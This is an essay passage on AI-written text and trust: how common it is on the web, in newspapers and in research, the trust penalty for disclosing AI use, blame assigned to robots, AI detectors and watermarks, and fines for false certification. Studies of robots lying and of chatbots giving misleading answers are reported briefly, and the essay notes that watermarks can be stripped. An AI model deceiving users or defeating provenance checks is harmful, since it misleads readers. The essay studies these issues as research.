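Scientific writing shows a similar change. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) analysed 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. More complex prose went with a better chance of publication among papers written without AI, but with a worse chance among AI-assisted papers. The data end in June 2024 and can't show that AI caused the reversal, but an editor who still took polished prose as a good sign would often have been wrong.

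### How much published text is AI-written?

The best estimate of how much of the web contains AI-generated text comes from Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages, ran detection software on them and corrected for the software's errors. By August 2026, about 24% of pages contained text that AI had written or edited. The share was 27.5% on the least connected sites, such as those of small businesses, and 11.6% on the most central ones. The overall share has been growing by about eight percentage points a year since early 2025.

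In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) reported that one detector flagged only 10% of English-language pages as written with AI in July 2026. They did not correct for the detector's errors, which may explain part of the gap. The detector flagged over a third of pages dated after ChatGPT's release, but Pew Research Center, which published the study, notes that only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date.

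Web addresses also give a rough idea of how common AI is in company and official text. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on about 10% of .com pages and about 1% of .gov pages in 2026, though many .com pages are not company statements.

*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) examined 186,000 articles from the summer of 2025. The detector Pangram, whose chief executive co-wrote the paper, classed 9.1% as partly or wholly AI-written. The rate was 1.7% at papers with a circulation above 100,000. At three leading national papers, opinion pieces, whose value depends most on whose opinion they express, were over six times as likely as news articles to contain AI text. Only seven of 200 flagged articles disclosed the use of AI.

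Estimates for research depend on the field and the kind of text:

| Kind of text | Period | Share flagged as AI-written |
|---|---|---|
| Medical articles | since January 2022 | 2.7% of 7,251 |
| Abstracts of publicly funded Japanese projects | fiscal year 2026 | 19.2% of 12,101 |
| Proofs in papers on the preprint archive arXiv | August 2026 | 17.6% |

The medical figure comes from *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature* (2026) and is low partly because it includes months before ChatGPT existed. Only six of the 195 flagged articles disclosed AI use, which fits the low disclosure rates at journals generally. The Japanese figure comes from *Analysis of Potential Generative AI Use in Abstracts of KAKENHI-Funded Projects* (2026), and the one for proofs from *SnapJudge* (2026).

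The example depends on the share of texts that nobody checked, which none of these numbers measures. An engineer may have checked every line of an AI-written page against a test report, and people also sign careless text they wrote themselves. Still, the newspaper study gives some reason to think that AI-generated text is more likely to go unchecked. Russell and colleagues found invented claims in 41% of the articles classed as AI-generated, about eight times the rate in articles classed as human.

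### What disclosure does to trust

A writer who used AI and checked the result could say so. In *The Transparency Dilemma*, Schilke and Reimann (2025) report 13 experiments on how people react to disclosures of AI use. Participants judged professors, job applicants, designers, investment funds and others, some of whom disclosed that they had used AI. Participants consistently had less trust in those who disclosed it, whether or not disclosure was compulsory. The effect was weaker, but still present, among participants who liked technology.

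*Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* (Ober, 2025) describes experiments with more than 5,000 people. Students trusted a professor 16% less when they learned that he had used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer 20% less. Saying that AI had only proofread the work, or that a human had reviewed the output, did not help. Trust fell most when somebody else exposed the AI use.

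These results give writers a reason not to disclose that they used AI. Suppose a writer would lose 18% of her readers' trust by disclosing and 30% if she were exposed. She then loses less trust on average by staying silent, unless her chance of exposure is above 60% (18/30). The most conscientious writers may also be the most willing to disclose, in which case the penalty for disclosure falls mostly on those who least deserve it.

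Readers may be reasonable to trust a text less when they learn that its writer used AI, if people who use AI check their work less on average. A follow-up study by Schilke and Reimann, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), found that disclosure made people seem less typical of their role, less committed to the work and less authentic. The signalling account would predict the loss of perceived commitment, since visible effort is hard to fake. But hearing that a human had reviewed the output should have reassured readers who cared only about checking. Either participants didn't believe the review had happened, or they objected to AI for other reasons.

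Readers who think AI was involved can also judge the author more harshly without trusting the text less. *LLM or Human?* (2026) describes a study in which readers trusted the quality of a text equally whether or not they thought AI was involved, but considered the AI user less qualified and less hard-working.

Another experiment fits the idea that uncertainty lowers trust. Maurice Jakesch and colleagues showed people Airbnb host profiles, all written by humans, and told them that some or all were AI-written. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) explains that attributing profiles to AI lowered trust only when people believed they were seeing a mixture of human-written and AI-written profiles. Most of what people read online is now such a mixture. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) makes this point about Amazon, where readers can suspect any book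 of being AI-generated and have no reliable way to check.

### Signing what you don't feel you wrote

People often sign AI text without feeling that it is theirs. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people in July 2022 to produce postcards from New York and publish them online. Each participant wrote one postcard themselves, edited an AI draft for another, chose among three AI drafts for a third, and accepted an AI text unchanged for the fourth. They then said whether each text should belong to them or to the AI.

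Participants felt much less ownership of all three AI-assisted postcards than of the one they wrote, and editing up to 30 words made no significant difference. Yet for each AI method, only six or seven of the 30 participants mentioned the AI when they filled in the author's name. Over half thought labelling AI text should not be compulsory. One said it should be fine "as long as the person using the AI reviews the text". Another expected people to be offended that a writer couldn't be bothered to write.

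In December 2022 the researchers told 96 people that one postcard came from an AI and another from a human ghostwriter. Participants again signed text that they didn't feel they owned, and the gap between felt ownership and signing was larger with the human ghostwriter. So people don't do this only with AI, though AI makes ghostwriting available to everyone.

Feeling that you own a text is different from being answerable for it. A minister may feel no attachment to a speechwriter's sentence and still defend it. But people may take less care over words that don't feel like theirs. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) raises this as a design problem, since writing tools may save effort but weaken the writer's sense of responsibility. More involvement seems to help. *AnchoredAI* (2025) cites Joshi and Vogel's finding that people who wrote longer prompts felt more invested in the result.

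### Whom do people blame?

If no person has signed a text, readers may blame the machine that wrote it. In an early experiment, a robot called Robovie miscounted the items students found in a scavenger hunt and so denied them a $20 prize. Live Science's *Humans Willing to Blame Robots for Causing Harm* reports that most of the students argued with it, and some accused it of lying or cheating. About 65% of the 40 students held it at least somewhat morally accountable. They considered it less accountable than a person but more accountable than a vending machine.

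Kneer (2021) compared robots with humans directly in *Can a robot lie?*, an experiment with 399 participants. He found that people would say that a robot intended to deceive, call its false statement a lie, and blame it as they would a person.

In a study of 498 people, described in Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, participants disapproved most of a robot that concealed one of its capacities, but accepted a lie told to spare someone pain. *Will humans accept robots that can lie?* (Brewer Gillham, 2024) reports that they usually blamed third parties, such as developers, for the deceptions they found unacceptable.

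These findings are compatible, because people can blame a robot and its maker at once, as they might blame both an employee and a firm. They give Cappelen and Dever some support by showing that ordinary speakers don't reserve the word "lie" for humans, but they don't show that a robot can answer for what it says. Most of the studies concern robots with bodies, and a paragraph on a web page may provoke less indignation.

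Zhan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found in *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems* that people's views on who was responsible for ChatGPT's misleading answers varied with their education and with how often they thought such answers occurred. Users became more cautious after encountering a misleading answer, but trusted the system more once they saw advantages in using it. They may therefore regain trust in a chatbot because it is useful, even when its accuracy does not justify that trust.

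### Labels and detectors

Readers tend to treat an "AI-generated" label as evidence of whether a text is true or whether anyone checked it. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026) describes an experiment in which the label made both true and false headlines seem less accurate and less worth sharing, even when a human had written them. The researchers thought participants took the label to mean that no human had supervised the work.

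When only some items carry a warning, readers give more credence to the rest, even after someone explains the policy to them. So if honest writers label their text and others don't, careless unlabelled text gains credibility. The European Union's exemption for text under editorial responsibility avoids some of this problem by letting a publisher answer for a text instead of labelling it.

Labels can also describe the risk of harm. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) discusses research that tested labels saying a post was made with AI and labels saying it could mislead. Both reduced belief in misleading posts, but the second kind did more to discourage sharing. However, somebody has to judge whether a post could mislead, and readers need a reason to trust that judgement.

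Detectors don't depend on the writer's honesty, and they are useful because readers often can't identify AI text unaided. *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (2025) notes that people are increasingly unable to recognise it, even when they know a lot about language models. The best detectors now rarely mistake human text for AI text. In *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, Jessica Hullman reviews audits of Pangram and estimates that it wrongly flags about one in 10,000 ordinary human texts. It misses about one in 250 AI texts.

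In an outside audit by Epoch AI, Pangram flagged none of 495 human passages and all 297 AI passages written from simple prompts. When the prompt asked for a particular author's style, it missed 30 of 297, or about 10%. With no false positives in 495 passages, the true false positive rate could still be as high as about 0.6%. Pangram's own test of 15,420 documents by students writing in their second language also produced no false positives, which lowers that limit to about 0.02% for these writers.

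Error rates depend heavily on the detector and the kind of text. *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?* (2026) tested a statistical method called Alpha on computer science papers from before ChatGPT. Alpha wrongly attributed 13.1% of review papers to AI, compared with 1.9% of other papers, while another detector, Pangram, flagged none. Visokay and colleagues found that a third detector, Binoculars, caught only about 15% of AI text in languages other than English.

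If AI wrote 1,000 of 10,000 texts and a detector catches 900 of those 1,000, the reliability of its flags depends on how often it wrongly flags human writing. At a rate of one in 10,000, it will wrongly flag about one of the 9,000 human texts, and nearly every flag will be right. At 13.1%, it will wrongly flag 1,179 of them, and fewer than half of its flags will be right (900 of 2,079).

Mixed documents are even harder to classify. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026) reports that Pangram rated an article 93% human although it openly included long passages by ChatGPT. Unaltered sentences also changed category when the surrounding text did. These are only a few trials, and they don't contradict the audits, which Hullman says don't cover small pieces of a larger text. But they are a good reason not to accuse someone of using AI based on one paragraph.

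A perfect detector would still flag the engineer's sentence about the two minutes, even though she had checked it, and would pass a figure that a colleague had typed from a bad memory. Hullman says that Pangram detects who strung the words together, which is different from detecting who came up with the ideas. Detection can still be a useful clue to carelessness where AI text and carelessness go together, as they seem to in newspapers.

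### Provenance records

A provenance record attaches a text's history to the text. The C2PA standard does this for files. Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* that such systems should be part of a wider effort to make AI sources trustworthy. A good record could show that the engineer opened the test report before she approved the manual.

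Anyone can copy the words without the record. A watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern in the words, is copied with them. But Cetemen and Ozdenoren cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and colleagues that, under fairly natural assumptions, an attacker with limited resources can remove any strong watermark without spoiling the text. In Cetemen and Ozdenoren's own model, even perfect watermarks might leave workers better or worse off, depending on the market.

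A missing record proves little unless nearly all honest writers keep one. Even a complete record, like the signatures that agents attach to their messages, does not show whether the claim is true.

### Making a false signature expensive

The remaining remedy is for a person to declare, "I have checked this and will answer for it." If people can make this declaration without effort or risk, those who haven't checked will make it too. In the example, all the reports would then carry it, and a reader would be back at 87.2%.

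Suppose instead that there are 100 reports, 40 of them checked, and that a penalty persuades the signers of 54 of the 60 unchecked ones to leave the declaration off. The 46 reports that carry it are then right

(40 × 0.98 + 6 × 0.80) / 46 = 0.957, or 95.7% of the time.

That nearly restores the old level of trust, and readers also learn to be wary of the other 54.

The penalty needed to make checking worthwhile depends on how often readers find errors. Suppose that checking a report costs a writer £200 of her time and lowers the chance of an error from 20% to 2%, and that she pays a fine for each error readers find. If readers find every error, checking is worthwhile once 18% of the fine exceeds £200, so the fine must be above about £1,110. If they find only one error in five, the fine must be five times as large. The risk of losing her reputation could also give her a reason to check, if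 she has a reputation to lose.

Such a fine would also fall on honest signers, who still make errors in 2% of their reports. If signers have to answer for their errors, those who checked can produce the test report and explain the mistake. Fining only those who can't would punish carelessness rather than bad luck. This is also why the courts' certificates under penalty of perjury are worth more than a ticked box on a submission form.

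Two machine-learning conferences offer a rough comparison. Hullman writes that ICLR required reviewers to disclose any use of AI, and that authors then received many reviews that appeared to be mostly AI-written. At ICML, watermarking caught reviewers who had chosen to join a group that promised not to use AI, a promise they could make without giving anything up.

The theory conference STOC tried more demanding measures, limiting each author to five submissions, ending anonymity and requiring a video in which the authors explain their paper. Someone who doesn't understand a paper will find it harder to make the video than to tick a box, though a model could write the script, and live questions would be a better test. These measures also burden people who did nothing wrong. A nervous speaker may explain her proof badly even if she knows it perfectly, and reviewers who can see authors' names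 may be kinder to famous ones.

### Should readers care who wrote it?

An opposing view is that all this effort is misdirected. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* asks what a reader would learn about the reasoning in a text if a detector attributed every sentence perfectly. On this view, readers should judge what a text says and how often its source has been right. Marchal and colleagues describe their own approach as close to reliabilism.

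Insisting on a human author can also protect status. Kusumegi and colleagues found that researchers posted more papers after they took up AI. The increase was largest for those with Asian names at Asian institutions, at 43% to 89% depending on the archive, compared with 24% to 46% for researchers with Caucasian names in English-speaking countries. Good English had given the second group an advantage unrelated to the quality of their research, and a rule against AI prose would restore it. Schwitzgebel has a reason for favouring texts that experts composed, but that preference would still disadvantage experts who write poorly in English.

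This argument is persuasive about authorship. The example only required someone to check the report, even if they didn't write it by hand. But dropping the old signal may protect high-status authors even more. Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer learn much from prose may rely on an author's reputation and university instead, which would hurt the same newcomers.

Track records are also less helpful than they sound. On Freelancer.com, what employers could see about a worker apart from the application, including past ratings, explained only about 3% of the differences in ability. Records also change slowly. If a firm stops checking most of its reports and its accuracy falls from 96.2% to 87.2%, a customer who verifies 50 of them should expect about six errors instead of two. Until she has checked that many, the firm's old record will make her too confident, and most customers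 will never check that many.

Judging a text by its content works well for a proof or a piece of code that the reader can test, but badly for a pump's running limit, because a customer who could test the limit would not need the manual. Someone also has to establish which of a source's past claims were wrong. Hullman recalls Brandom's thought experiment about a community whose members form true beliefs by reliable processes but can never give reasons for them. Brandom concluded that they would not even have the idea of reliability. A firm's customers are better off than that community only if somebody at the firm will look up the test and explain what went wrong when a seal burns out after ninety seconds.
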